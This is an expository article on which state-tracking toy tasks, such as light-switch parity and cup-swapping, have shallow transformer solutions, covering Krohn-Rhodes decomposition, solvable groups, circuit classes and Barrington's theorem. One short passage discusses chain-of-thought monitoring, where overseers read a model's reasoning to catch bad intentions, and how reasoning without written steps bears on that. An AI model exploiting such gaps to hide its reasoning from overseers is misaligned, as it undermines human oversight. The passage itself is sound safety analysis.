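# Which toy tasks force step-by-step reasoning: the evidence from algebraic automata theory

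## State-tracking tasks and what counts as a shortcut

State tracking is the task of reading a sequence of updates and reporting the resulting state. Researchers who want to know whether a neural network reasons step by step often test it on small artificial versions of this task, because they can generate endless examples and know the right state after every update. Some of these toy tasks need very few steps. Researchers can tell which ones by using algebraic automata theory, which Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes founded in the 1960s, which is why the theory often appears in papers on language models.

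In one task, a light switch starts in the off position, each line of a list reads either "flip" or "do nothing", and the question is whether the light is on at the end. In another, a ball is under one of five cups in a row. The lines read "swap cups 1 and 3", "swap cups 3 and 5", "swap cups 4 and 2" and so on, and the question is where the ball ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses nearly the same two examples and notes that many tasks resemble the cup task, including tracking people who trade coins in a story, a program that swaps the values of its variables, and chess moves in a notation that gives only the starting and target squares.

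Most people would do both tasks by going down the list and keeping the current state in mind. The switch does not require this, because one can count the flips in any order, or split the list among ten helpers and add up their totals. The light is on if the total is odd. But counting the swaps will not find the ball, because the same swaps in a different order can leave it under a different cup.

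Current language models also show this difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates to a program variable into four types: writing it once, overwriting it, changing it relative to its old value (x = x + 5), and swapping it with another variable. The switch belongs with the relative changes, and the five cups belong with the swaps. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two types, but their accuracy on relative changes and swaps fell as the sequences grew longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

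### The algebra of updates

A semiautomaton is the formal version of a thing whose state changes with each input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a paper that much of the later work takes as its starting point, define it as a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs Σ, and a rule δ that gives the next state for each pair:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

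For the switch, Q contains "off" and "on", Σ contains "flip" and "do nothing", and the rule is the obvious one.

Algebraically, each input is a map from the set of states to itself. "Flip", for example, sends off to on and on to off. Applying two inputs in a row composes their maps. All the maps that input sequences can produce, together with composition, form the transformation semigroup of the semiautomaton. The switch has two such maps, one that exchanges the states and one that leaves them unchanged. Three cups have six, one for each order in which three objects can be arranged, and five cups have 120.

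A semigroup's operation only has to be associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc), so it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first. A group also has an element that changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Flips and swaps are their own inverses, so the switch and the cups give groups. A memory cell with the inputs "set to 1" and "set to 2" does not, because each input overwrites the old value and no later input can recover it. The switch's group is C2, addition modulo 2. The group of all rearrangements of three cups is S3, and that of five cups is S5.

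A group is commutative if the order in which its elements are combined never affects the result. C2 is commutative, but S3 is not. If cups A, B and C are in a row, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

S3 nevertheless has a switch inside it. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and S3 has one with three elements: leaving the row alone, moving every cup one place to the right (with the last going round to the front), and moving every cup one place to the left. These rotations combine like addition modulo 3, so the subgroup is a copy of C3. The other three elements of S3 are the single swaps. Every rotation takes an even number of swaps, so combining two rotations or two single swaps gives a rotation, while combining one of each gives a single swap. The two classes therefore have the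 same multiplication table as the switch.

The classes are the cosets of C3, and the smaller group they form is the quotient of S3 by C3. This works because C3 is a normal subgroup, which means that for every element g of S3, the products gn, with n running through C3, form the same set as the products ng. "Leave alone" and "swap the first two" also form a subgroup of S3, but it is not normal. If we divide S3 into cosets of that subgroup, the class of a product can depend on which members we multiply, so the classes have no multiplication table.

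Counting the swaps is therefore enough to solve part of the three-cup task, which is whether their total number is odd. The rest of the task concerns rotations, which also form a commutative group. Groups that can be broken down into commutative pieces in this way are called solvable. S3 is solvable but S5 is not, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

The word problem of a group is the task of computing the product of a sequence of its elements. For the switch, with 1 for a flip and 0 for no action, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 has the product 0. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives a small program as an example for S3: set x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, swap x and y, swap y and z, swap x and y again, and report x, which is now 2. An experimenter may ask for the product after every element or only at the end.

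### Depth in transformers and recurrent networks

The depth of a computation is the number of stages that must run one after another, no matter how much work is done in parallel within each stage. The ten helpers working on their pieces of the list do a lot of work, but their computation has little depth.

A recurrent network is deep in this sense. Its state is a vector of numbers, and at each input it computes a new state from the old one and the input, so it cannot compute the hundredth state before the ninety-ninth. It can simulate any semiautomaton step by step if its update can represent the rule δ, and its depth grows in proportion to the length of the input.

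By contrast, a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector and passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from many positions at once, and a small network then processes each position separately. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and in a language model it yields one new token. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper.

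*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) derives upper bounds on the depth of a network with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers, allowing only simple operations on at most two numbers at a time. The bound grows as L(log T + log D) for a transformer and as (L + T) log D for a recurrent network. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight stages. The logarithm of T comes from attention, since adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Much of the theory instead allows a single operation to add or count any number of inputs. Attention then takes a constant number of stages, and so does the whole forward pass, which is what "constant depth" means below.

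A transformer gains depth by writing text. In a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a chain of T tokens puts T passes in a row. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the only way for information to get from a later layer back to an earlier one. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after every swap is in effect a recurrent network that stores its state in the text.

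A model that looks recurrent can still perform a shallow computation. State-space models update a state at each input, but in the most common versions the update only multiplies the old state by one term and adds another, and both terms depend only on the input. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to one update of the same form. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that a computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish after about log₂ T rounds for T inputs.

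### Three meanings of "step by step"

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length T, that reproduces the semiautomaton exactly while its depth grows more slowly than T. They also require that width grow only polynomially in T. Without this limit the definition would be trivial, because a very wide network could store the answer to every possible input, which for a hundred lines about the switch means 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

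"Step by step" could still mean several things. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe four algorithms that a transformer could in principle use to compose rearrangements. Depth grows logarithmically in two of them, and in a different way in each of the other two. One of the logarithmic algorithms combines neighbouring updates in blocks. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd, then finds the rest in much the same way.

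| Depth | Stages for 1,024 updates | What the network holds on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the length | about 1,024 | the state after each update, computed from the state before |
| Logarithmic in the length | about 10 | the net effect of blocks of 2, 4, 8, ... neighbouring updates |
| Constant | the same as for 8 updates | totals over the whole input, such as the number of flips |

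Most people use "step-by-step reasoning" to mean computation whose depth is proportional to the length of the input. Layer 1 of a transformer produces the state after the first update, layer 2 produces the state after the second, and so on. A transformer that works this way needs as many layers as there are updates.

The logarithmic-depth method relies on associativity. With eight swaps, it combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, leaving four rearrangements, then two, then one. This works for every semiautomaton, including the five cups, so in this weaker sense every state-tracking task has a shortcut. The stages must still run in order, and their number grows with the length of the input, but the method finds the ball's position after the eighth swap without computing its position after the third.

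The most extreme shortcuts have constant depth. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer is enough for the switch task. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions, which gives the number of flips, and the small network that follows determines whether that number is odd or even. The three-cup task also has a constant-depth solution even though the order of the swaps matters, so a task can depend on order and still have a shortcut. The five-cup task has no constant-depth solution unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

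These statements are all about growth. A transformer with thirty layers has enough depth to follow ten swaps one at a time, so its success on ten swaps is weak evidence of which method it used.

The literature uses "inherently serial" inconsistently. He and colleagues apply it to a task if no constant-depth circuit of reasonable size solves it on every input. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply it only to problems that remain unsolvable even when the depth may grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length. The five-cups task is therefore serial by the first definition, if the conjecture holds, but parallel by the second. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, list parity, which is the switch task, among the inherently serial problems that no constant-depth transformer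 can solve. This is hard to reconcile with the one-layer solution. The disagreement may partly come from different assumptions about numerical precision. Counting up to T takes about log₂ T bits, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* places transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length, below the level that contains the switch task. A claim that a task is or isn't serial is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what depth and precision it assumes.

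### Why it matters, and the other kind of shortcut

Interpretability researchers study what a network computes internally, and they like toy tasks because they know in advance which intermediate values to look for. But a small transformer trained on the switch may reach near-perfect accuracy by counting lines, without learning to carry a state forward. Even if it reports the state after every line, it can compute each report from a separate count of the lines so far, without using the previous report. Researchers who set out to study sequential reasoning may then be examining a network that does none.

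It is easy to mistake a task for a sequential one because tasks are usually defined step by step, even when they can be computed another way. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) study a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, on a task they describe as strictly sequential. Each input x turns the state s into s·x + 1, modulo 50. But an input x followed by an input y turns s into s·xy + (y + 1), which is also one multiplication and one addition. Neighbouring steps can therefore be merged in pairs, as in a state-space model, so the task has a shortcut of logarithmic depth or less. An input of 0 also sets the state to 1 regardless of earlier inputs. The shortcut does not invalidate their experiment, because they search for the intermediate states directly, and they warn that "accuracy alone cannot distinguish multi-step computation from shortcuts".

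Shortcuts also matter for AI safety. Korbak and colleagues hope that overseers can catch an AI system's bad intentions by reading its chain of thought. They argue in part that long serial reasoning has to pass through that text. A model's success on a toy task without writing anything is evidence against this argument only if the task has no constant-depth shortcut.

Most of the machine-learning literature uses "shortcut" in a statistical sense. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The paper's best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Pan and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they report that language models often link a question directly to its answer and skip the facts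 in between. A shortcut in the computational sense is a correct solution. Counting flips, for example, gives the right answer for every list and is arguably the better method.

The same strategy can be a shortcut on one task and a spurious rule on another. Pan and colleagues describe models that do arithmetic as if the order of the operations didn't matter, even where it does. That assumption is correct for the switch, where it yields a constant-depth shortcut, but for the cups it is a spurious rule that new orderings expose.

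A network can also learn a sound method badly. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on lists in which about half the lines were flips, and accuracy fell when they tested on lists with a different share of flips. Their explanation is that the network counts the flips, but has learned which totals are odd only for totals that came up often in training. Counting is the correct constant-depth method, but the failure looks exactly like the one in the cow-on-the-beach example.

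The usual remedy for shortcuts, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend, is to test on data that differ systematically from the training data. Such tests catch networks that rely on spurious cues or have only partly learned to count. But a network that has learned to count properly will pass them all, with the same accuracy as one that followed every line. To tell those two apart, an experimenter needs either a task without a constant-depth solution or a way to inspect the network's intermediate computations.

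## Proofs that many tasks have shallow solutions

Experimenters who want a task without a constant-depth solution need to know which tasks have one. Mathematicians had worked out most of the answer by the late 1980s. Liu and colleagues used their results to explicitly construct, for a given semiautomaton and input length, the weights of a transformer that outputs every state correctly. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but experiments are needed to find out whether training finds them.

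### Composing updates in pairs

In their first theorem, Liu and colleagues build a transformer that carries out the pairwise method, which works for every semiautomaton. The transformer stores each update as a list of where the ball would end up from each cup, rather than storing the ball's position. "Swap cups 1 and 3" becomes [3 2 1 4 5], because a ball under cup 1 moves to cup 3, a ball under cup 3 moves to cup 1, and the others stay where they are. "Swap cups 3 and 5" becomes [1 2 5 4 3]. To combine the two, the transformer replaces each entry in the first list with the entry at that position in the second. A ball that starts under cup 1 goes to cup 3 and then to cup 5, and the combined list is [5 2 1 4 3].

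Two more swaps, first of cups 4 and 2 and then cups 1 and 2, combine the same way into [2 4 3 1 5]. Combining the two results gives [5 4 2 1 3], the effect of all four swaps. The first two combinations do not depend on each other, so the network can compute them at the same time.

The transformer has to output the state after every update, so in layer 1 each position combines its own list with the list one place earlier. In layer 2 it uses the list two places earlier, and in layer 3 the list four places earlier, so after three layers each position holds the net effect of the last eight updates. Positions near the start have too few earlier updates to combine, so Liu and colleagues put extra tokens in front of the input, each with the instruction "go to the starting state". In each layer, one attention head fetches the position's own list, a second head fetches the earlier one, and the multilayer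 perceptron (MLP), the small network that follows the attention, combines them.

The depth is exactly log₂ T, rounded up, which is 7 layers for 100 updates and 17 for 100,000. For |Q| states, each position needs a vector of 2|Q| + 2 numbers, or 12 for the five cups, and the number of MLP units grows as |Q|². Working with lists takes far fewer units than working with a multiplication table. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a paper on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, uses |G|² units to multiply two elements of a group G, which is 14,400 units for S5, compared with about a hundred for the lists.

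Computer scientists call the pairwise method a parallel scan. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) use it to run state-space models in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, and point out that the total work can stay proportional to the input length. The number of operations needed to combine two updates depends on their form. Multiplying two general N × N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations, but if every column has only one nonzero entry, it takes about N, and the product has the same form. The lists for the cups are matrices of this kind. For example, if a ball under cup 1 moves to cup 3, column 1 has a 1 in row 3 and zeros elsewhere.

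The first theorem applies equally to the switch and the five cups, so logarithmic depth cannot distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The useful distinction is whether a task can be solved at constant depth, and finding that out requires decomposing its semiautomaton.

### The Krohn-Rhodes theorem

Krohn and Rhodes (1965), in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I*, proved that every finite semiautomaton decomposes into a feed-forward cascade of simple groups and resettable memory units.

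In a cascade, the components stand in a row. The first one reads the input, and each later one reads the input together with the states of the components before it. Nothing flows back. Formally, component i receives

σ⁽ⁱ⁾ = φ⁽ⁱ⁾(q⁽¹⁾, ..., q⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, σ)

where σ is the original input, q⁽¹⁾ to q⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ are the states of the earlier components, and φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a fixed function. Shakerinava and colleagues compare this to a stack of neural network layers with skip connections, which carry the original input past each layer.

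Two light switches in a cascade can count the 1s in an input modulo 4. The first switch flips at every 1. The second flips only if the first was on when the 1 arrived, like a carried digit in addition. If we write the second switch before the first, the pair goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then returns to 00. Two independent switches cannot do this, because two 1s in a row would return both to their starting positions.

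The wreath product of two components contains every possible cascade of them. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, define each element as a pair consisting of an update for the first component and a rule that assigns an update of the second component to each state of the first. Two switches give 2 × 2² = 8 elements, because the first switch either flips or doesn't, and the rule sets whether the second flips for each of the first's two states. The counter modulo 4 uses four of these eight elements.

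A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the subgroup that contains only the identity. It therefore has no smaller quotient to split off, and it plays the role that primes play in arithmetic. The memory unit, or flip-flop, has two states and three inputs: "set to a", "set to b" and "leave alone". According to the multiplication table in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026), a sequence of inputs has the same effect as its last "set", or no effect if it contains none.

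*Complexity of Finite Semigroups* (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2025) gives the theorem in its modern form: every finite semigroup S divides a wreath product of flip-flops and simple groups that divide S. "Divides" means that S is a quotient of a subsemigroup of the larger semigroup. For a semiautomaton, the cascade may therefore have more states than the original, and a fixed table translates its states back. Since the simple groups must divide S, the cascade needs only those that the original already contains in some form, so a task with no complicated groups can be done by a cascade without them.

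Some tasks need no groups. A semigroup is aperiodic if it contains no group with more than one element. Equivalently, if we repeat any of its elements often enough, further repetitions change nothing. "Move one step left" on a line with a wall at each end has this property, because the walker eventually reaches the wall and stays there, but "flip" does not, because the light keeps switching on and off. Margolis and colleagues state as a corollary that the aperiodic semigroups are exactly the ones that flip-flops alone can build. Groups are needed when a task involves something like counting in a cycle.

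### Solvable groups

The remaining question is which simple groups a task contains. To find out, one looks for a normal subgroup, records the quotient, and does the same to the subgroup until only the identity is left. If every quotient along the way is commutative, the group is solvable. S4, the group of all rearrangements of four cups, breaks down in three stages:

S4 ▷ A4 ▷ V4 ▷ 1

A4 contains the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. The four elements of V4 are leaving the cups alone and the three double swaps (1 with 2 and 3 with 4; 1 with 3 and 2 with 4; 1 with 4 and 2 with 3).

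| Stage | Number of elements | Quotient | What the quotient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 to A4 | 24 to 12 | C2 | whether the number of swaps is odd |
| A4 to V4 | 12 to 4 | C3 | how the three ways of pairing the cups have rotated |
| V4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | C2 × C2 | which double swap remains |

The middle row comes from the three ways to divide four cups into two pairs. Rearranging the cups can also rearrange these three pairings, and the elements of V4 are the rearrangements that leave all three unchanged. Ignoring V4 therefore turns the four-cup task into a task about three objects, and the quotient of S4 by V4 is a copy of S3. The last quotient, C2 × C2, consists of two independent switches.

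V4 also splits into two copies of C2, so the simple pieces of S4 are C2, C3, C2 and C2. Their sizes multiply to 24, the size of S4. By the Jordan-Hölder theorem, every way of breaking a finite group down completely gives the same simple pieces. In a solvable group, the simple pieces are all counters modulo a prime.

The procedure stops early for five cups. S5 has the normal subgroup A5, the 60 even rearrangements, with quotient C2. But A5 is simple and not commutative, so there is no next stage. A5 is also the smallest non-solvable group, so every group with fewer than 60 elements is solvable. Burnside proved that a group is solvable if at most two different primes divide its size, and Feit and Thompson proved that every group of odd size is solvable. In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes used both theorems to work out, in important cases, which machines one can build from counters, delays and memory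 units, almost the same question that later came up about transformers.

A semiautomaton is solvable if all the groups in its decomposition are solvable. Solvability differs from Krohn-Rhodes complexity, which Margolis and colleagues define as the smallest number of groups in any such decomposition. These groups do not have to be simple, so every group with more than one element has complexity 1, including those of the switch and the five cups. Terzić and colleagues write that the depth a state-space model needs is proportional to the complexity of its task's group. That cannot be right under this definition, and the number of stages in the breakdown is probably a better guide to the depth needed.

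### One layer for a counter, one for a memory

Liu and colleagues' second theorem shows that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any solvable semiautomaton. The two basic parts of the construction, the modular counter and the memory unit, each take one transformer layer.

The counter requires the sum of the inputs, but attention computes averages. Two flips in four lines and three flips in six lines both average one half, although two is even and three is odd. Liu and colleagues solve this with an extra token at the start of the input, which absorbs part of the attention. At position t, each of the t inputs so far gets weight 1, and the extra token gets weight 2T − t. The weights always sum to 2T, so attention returns the total so far divided by 2T at every position.

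The MLP then turns the total into a remainder, using four units for each possible total. A counter modulo n over T inputs needs up to 4nT units, or 800 for a switch (n = 2) and 100 lines. These units are the only part of the construction for solvable groups that grows with input length. Units that compute a sine wave would make them unnecessary, because a wave with the right period repeats every n steps.

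The memory unit needs a different kind of attention, which puts nearly all its weight on one position. Position j scores c·j/T if its input sets the state, and c less than that if its input is "leave alone". The most recent "set" therefore has the highest score. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a large c makes the other weights negligible. With two states and 100 inputs, Liu and colleagues' choice of c gives each "set" at least 3,200 times the weight of the previous one. The MLP then only has to round the result.

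### Three cups in two rounds of counting

With these two parts, a transformer can solve tasks where order matters. Liu and colleagues explain the idea with a car on a circular road. If the road has three stops, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the car's task has the same group, S3, as the task with the three cups.

Each input is a pair (a, b). The car drives a stops in the direction it is facing, and then turns round if b is 1. If r stands for driving one stop and s for turning round, the input is rᵃsᵇ. Three stops bring the car back to where it was, so r³ = 1, and two turns cancel, so s² = 1. The last rule is

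sr = r⁻¹s

Turning round and then driving one stop has the same effect as backing up one stop and then turning round. For the cups, r moves every cup one place along and s swaps two cups.

A sequence of inputs gives a product rᵃ¹sᵇ¹rᵃ²sᵇ²... To simplify it, we use the last rule to move every s to the right-hand end. Each time an s passes an r, the sign of that r's exponent changes. When all of them have moved, the product has the form rᵃsᵇ with

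b = b₁ + b₂ + ... + bₙ (modulo 2)

a = a₁ + (−1)^(b₁) a₂ + (−1)^(b₁+b₂) a₃ + ... + (−1)^(b₁+...+bₙ₋₁) aₙ (modulo 3)

The car faces backwards after an odd number of turns, and the stops it travels while facing backwards count as negative.

Take the inputs (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (1,0). Step by step, the first product is rs. Multiplying by r gives rsr = r·r⁻¹s = s. Multiplying by r²s gives sr²s = r⁻²s² = r⁻², which equals r because r³ = 1. Multiplying by r gives r². The formula gives the same answer:

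| Input (a, b) | Turns before it | a with its sign | Sum so far, modulo 3 | Step-by-step product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | +1 | 1 | rs |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | s |
| (2, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | r |
| (1, 0) | 2 | +1 | 2 | r² |

There are 2 turns, so b = 0, and the signed sum is 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3.

Only the last column requires a chain of multiplications, each of which uses the one before. The other columns take two parallel rounds. In the first, all positions simultaneously count the turns before them and give their own a the right sign. In the second, each position sums the signed numbers up to that point. These two rounds of counting replace the sequential computation, and the number of rounds stays at two however many inputs there are.

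The running sums and the number of turns together also give the correct state after every input. As with the switch, though, the network does not compute any of these states from the previous one.

Liu and colleagues' general version uses four layers for this group: one to count turns, one to adjust the signs, one to add, and one to undo a change of coordinates. They need the last layer because they multiply each new input on the left, so later turns also affect earlier moves. Only the layers that count turns and add use attention to combine information from different positions.

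### From three cups to every solvable semiautomaton

Tracking four cups adds one more stage to the three-object solution. The network first solves the three-object task for the three ways to pair the cups. It uses the result to relabel each double swap, then counts the double swaps as two separate parities. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the total number of layers is the number for the normal subgroup plus the number for the quotient, plus two for the relabelling, so S4 needs 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 layers. Commutative groups need only one layer because they consist of independent counters that can run in parallel.

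The scheme requires that the group contain a copy of the quotient as a subgroup that shares only the identity with the normal subgroup. S3 and S4 meet this condition, but some solvable groups don't. The smallest noncommutative exception is the quaternion group, which has eight elements. For these groups, Liu and colleagues use the full wreath product, with one copy of the smaller network for each element of the quotient. This makes the network much wider, but each stage still adds at most three layers. Each stage divides the size of the group by at least two, so a solvable group G needs at most 3 log₂|G| layers.

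Inputs that overwrite the state require the memory unit. Suppose the light switch also has the inputs "set to on" and "set to off". To find its state, we look up the most recent "set" and subtract the number of flips before it from the number of flips so far. If there have been nine flips and the light was set to on after the sixth, it has flipped three times since, so it is off. For a noncommutative group, the network multiplies by the inverse of the earlier product instead of subtracting. Handling overwrites takes two layers on top of those for the group.

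That covers every semiautomaton whose inputs either rearrange the states or send them all to the same state. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem does the rest, since any semiautomaton with |Q| states has a cascade of such components with at most |Q| levels. Components on the same level run in parallel. The total depth is at most

3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q|

and the length of the input does not appear in it. Liu and colleagues also prove that no transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can do the same for a non-solvable semiautomaton, unless the conjecture about circuits is false.

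### A walk between two walls

For some tasks, even this construction uses far more layers than necessary. Liu and colleagues' third theorem is about a gridworld that is a line of cells with a wall at each end. The inputs are "left" and "right", and a move into a wall has no effect. The semigroup is aperiodic, so flip-flops alone are enough, but the standard decomposition needs more levels as the number of cells grows. By the theorem, two attention layers are enough for any number of cells.

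Adding up the moves gives the wrong cell once the walker has run into a wall. Suppose the walker starts in cell 0 of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and tries to move right five times and then left twice. Its positions after each move are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, but the running sum of the moves is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3.

The solution is to find the last moment when the walker was certainly at a wall. We go back from the end until we have seen as many different counts as there are cells. Here that takes us to the second move, and the counts from there on are 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3. The lowest count, 2, occurs at the second move and the highest, 5, at the fifth. Liu and colleagues prove that the walker is always at a wall after the later of these two moves, the left wall if the count is the lowest and the right wall if it is the highest. The walker was therefore in cell 3 after the fifth move. The count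 then drops by 2, which puts the walker in cell 1.

The transformer's first layer computes the running counts. In the second layer, each attention head finds the most recent position where the count differed from the current one by a particular amount. Four cells need seven heads, for differences from −3 to 3. The MLP then determines which wall came last. The stated depth of two assumes that the MLP can take the minimum of many numbers in one operation. With ordinary units, either the MLP's depth grows as the logarithm of the number of cells or its width grows exponentially.

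Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the task of matching brackets with limited nesting. Other researchers had already solved it with two layers, whereas the general construction by Liu and colleagues would need a depth of about 2ᴰ for brackets nested up to D deep. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem thus guarantees that a constant-depth solution exists, but the solution it gives may be much deeper than necessary.

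### What the solutions cost

The constant in "constant depth" can be very large. The table compares the first theorem, for an input of 100,000 updates, with the general bounds of the second. The width column counts only the MLP units that turn the states of earlier components into inputs for later ones. The bound allows 2^|Q| · |Q|^(2^|Q|) of these units for each type of input. The column leaves out the counters' tables of totals, which grow with the length of the input and make up most of the bound for two or three states and 100,000 updates. The last column gives the depth of the constructions made specifically for the cup tasks.

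| States | First theorem: layers | Second theorem: layers, at most | Second theorem: MLP units for the wiring, per type of input | Layers for that many cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 26 | 64 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 63 | 52,488 | 4 |
| 4 | 17 | 124 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 |
| 5 | 17 | 209 | about 7 × 10²³ | no constant-depth solution, if the conjecture holds |

The wiring takes so many units because a cascade may have up to 2^|Q| components, and the construction uses one unit for each combination of their states. These worst-case upper bounds can be loose, as the last column shows. The four-layer solution for three cups needs MLPs of only about 1,200 units for 100 updates.

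Taken at face value, the general bound for five states improves on the pairwise method only when the input is longer than 2²⁰⁹ updates, or about 10⁶³. The second theorem still shows that a fixed number of layers is enough for a solvable task, however long the input. But a real network may not solve the task at constant depth, since the pairwise method may need fewer layers at any length that anyone will test.

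The first theorem implies that seven layers are enough to track five cups through 100 swaps exactly, and 20 are enough for a million. Experimenters therefore can't rely on a non-solvable task of ordinary length to force a model with a few dozen layers to follow the updates one at a time. The difference between solvable and non-solvable tasks appears only when the input grows while the number of layers stays fixed.

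All three theorems also let the number of bits inside the network grow in proportion to log T, which the counter needs. Nowak and colleagues study transformers with a fixed number of bits, no information about positions, and sums computed strictly from left to right. They prove that these transformers can recognise only patterns with an aperiodic semigroup, however many layers, heads or units they have. Such a network can have memory units but cannot tell whether the number of flips is odd.

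One reason is rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a running total that increases by one each time gets stuck at 256. Nowak and colleagues' proof does not apply to transformers that have information about positions. Liu and colleagues' constructions use that information, so the two results are compatible. In practice, the limit also depends on the number format. In ordinary 32-bit floating point, the same running total stays exact up to about 16 million, far beyond the length of any toy task.

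## Proofs about non-solvable groups and their limits

If circuits of constant depth and reasonable size could track the five cups, then TC0 and NC1, two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe are different, would be the same. David Barrington proved this in a 1986 conference paper (journal version 1989). Liu and colleagues combined his result with a bound on what transformers can compute to prove their theorem about non-solvable tasks.

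### TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit passes a fixed number of input bits through a loop-free network of gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each length n.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) define TC0 with threshold gates. Each gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. The gate for "at most 3" outputs 0 on 110011, which contains four 1s. A problem is in TC0 if a family of circuits built from these gates solves it with constant depth and at most polynomial size in the input length n.

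The light switch is an easy case. With four lines, the light is on if exactly one or exactly three of them are flips. "Exactly three" means "at least three" and "at most three", so the circuit needs a layer of threshold gates, a layer of ANDs and a final OR. For n lines, it has about 1.5n gates and a constant depth of three.

In NC1, each gate reads at most two bits, but the depth may grow as any fixed multiple of log n. NC1 contains TC0, because two-input gates can do a threshold gate's counting in depth proportional to log n. It also contains the five-cup task, because the pairwise method takes about log₂ T rounds and combining two lists of five entries takes a fixed number of two-input gates. Nobody knows whether the five-cup task is also in TC0.

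### How to evaluate a formula by moving cups

Barrington showed that the five-cup task is as hard as any problem in NC1, by translating circuits into sequences of instructions for rearranging the balls. Each instruction names one input bit and two rearrangements, one to carry out if the bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. The sequence computes a formula if it leaves every ball in place when the formula is false and moves the balls by one particular 5-cycle when it is true. A 5-cycle sends all five balls round a single loop. For example, (12345) moves the balls under cups 1 to 4 to the next cup, and the ball under cup 5 to cup 1.

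The translation of AND rests on one calculation. Composing from left to right,

(12345)(13542)(54321)(24531) = (13254)

The table follows each ball through the four moves.

| Starting cup | After (12345) | After (13542) | After (54321) | After (24531) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The ball from cup 1 ends under cup 3, the ball from cup 3 ends under cup 2, and so on around the cycle (13254). Since (54321) is the inverse of (12345) and (24531) is the inverse of (13542), the product has the form ghg⁻¹h⁻¹. Algebraists call this the commutator of g and h.

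Now suppose we carry out (12345) and its inverse (54321) only if a bit x is 1, and (13542) and its inverse (24531) only if a bit y is 1. If x is 0, only (13542) and (24531) remain, and they cancel. The same happens with (12345) and (54321) if y is 0. The cups therefore move, in the cycle (13254), only if both bits are 1, so the four instructions compute x AND y.

Negation doesn't make a program longer. Suppose a program produces the cycle c if a formula is true and no change if it is false. Adding c⁻¹ at the end gives no change if the formula is true and c⁻¹ if it is false, and this c⁻¹ can be merged into the last instruction. OR then follows from AND and negation, since "x or y" is the negation of "not x and not y".

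For larger formulas, programs replace the single bits. If a program produces the wrong 5-cycle for its place in the commutator, renaming the cups throughout can turn that cycle into any other 5-cycle without lengthening the program. A gate uses each of its two sub-programs twice, once for the cycle and once for its inverse. The length therefore grows by a factor of at most four per level, and a formula of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ instructions.

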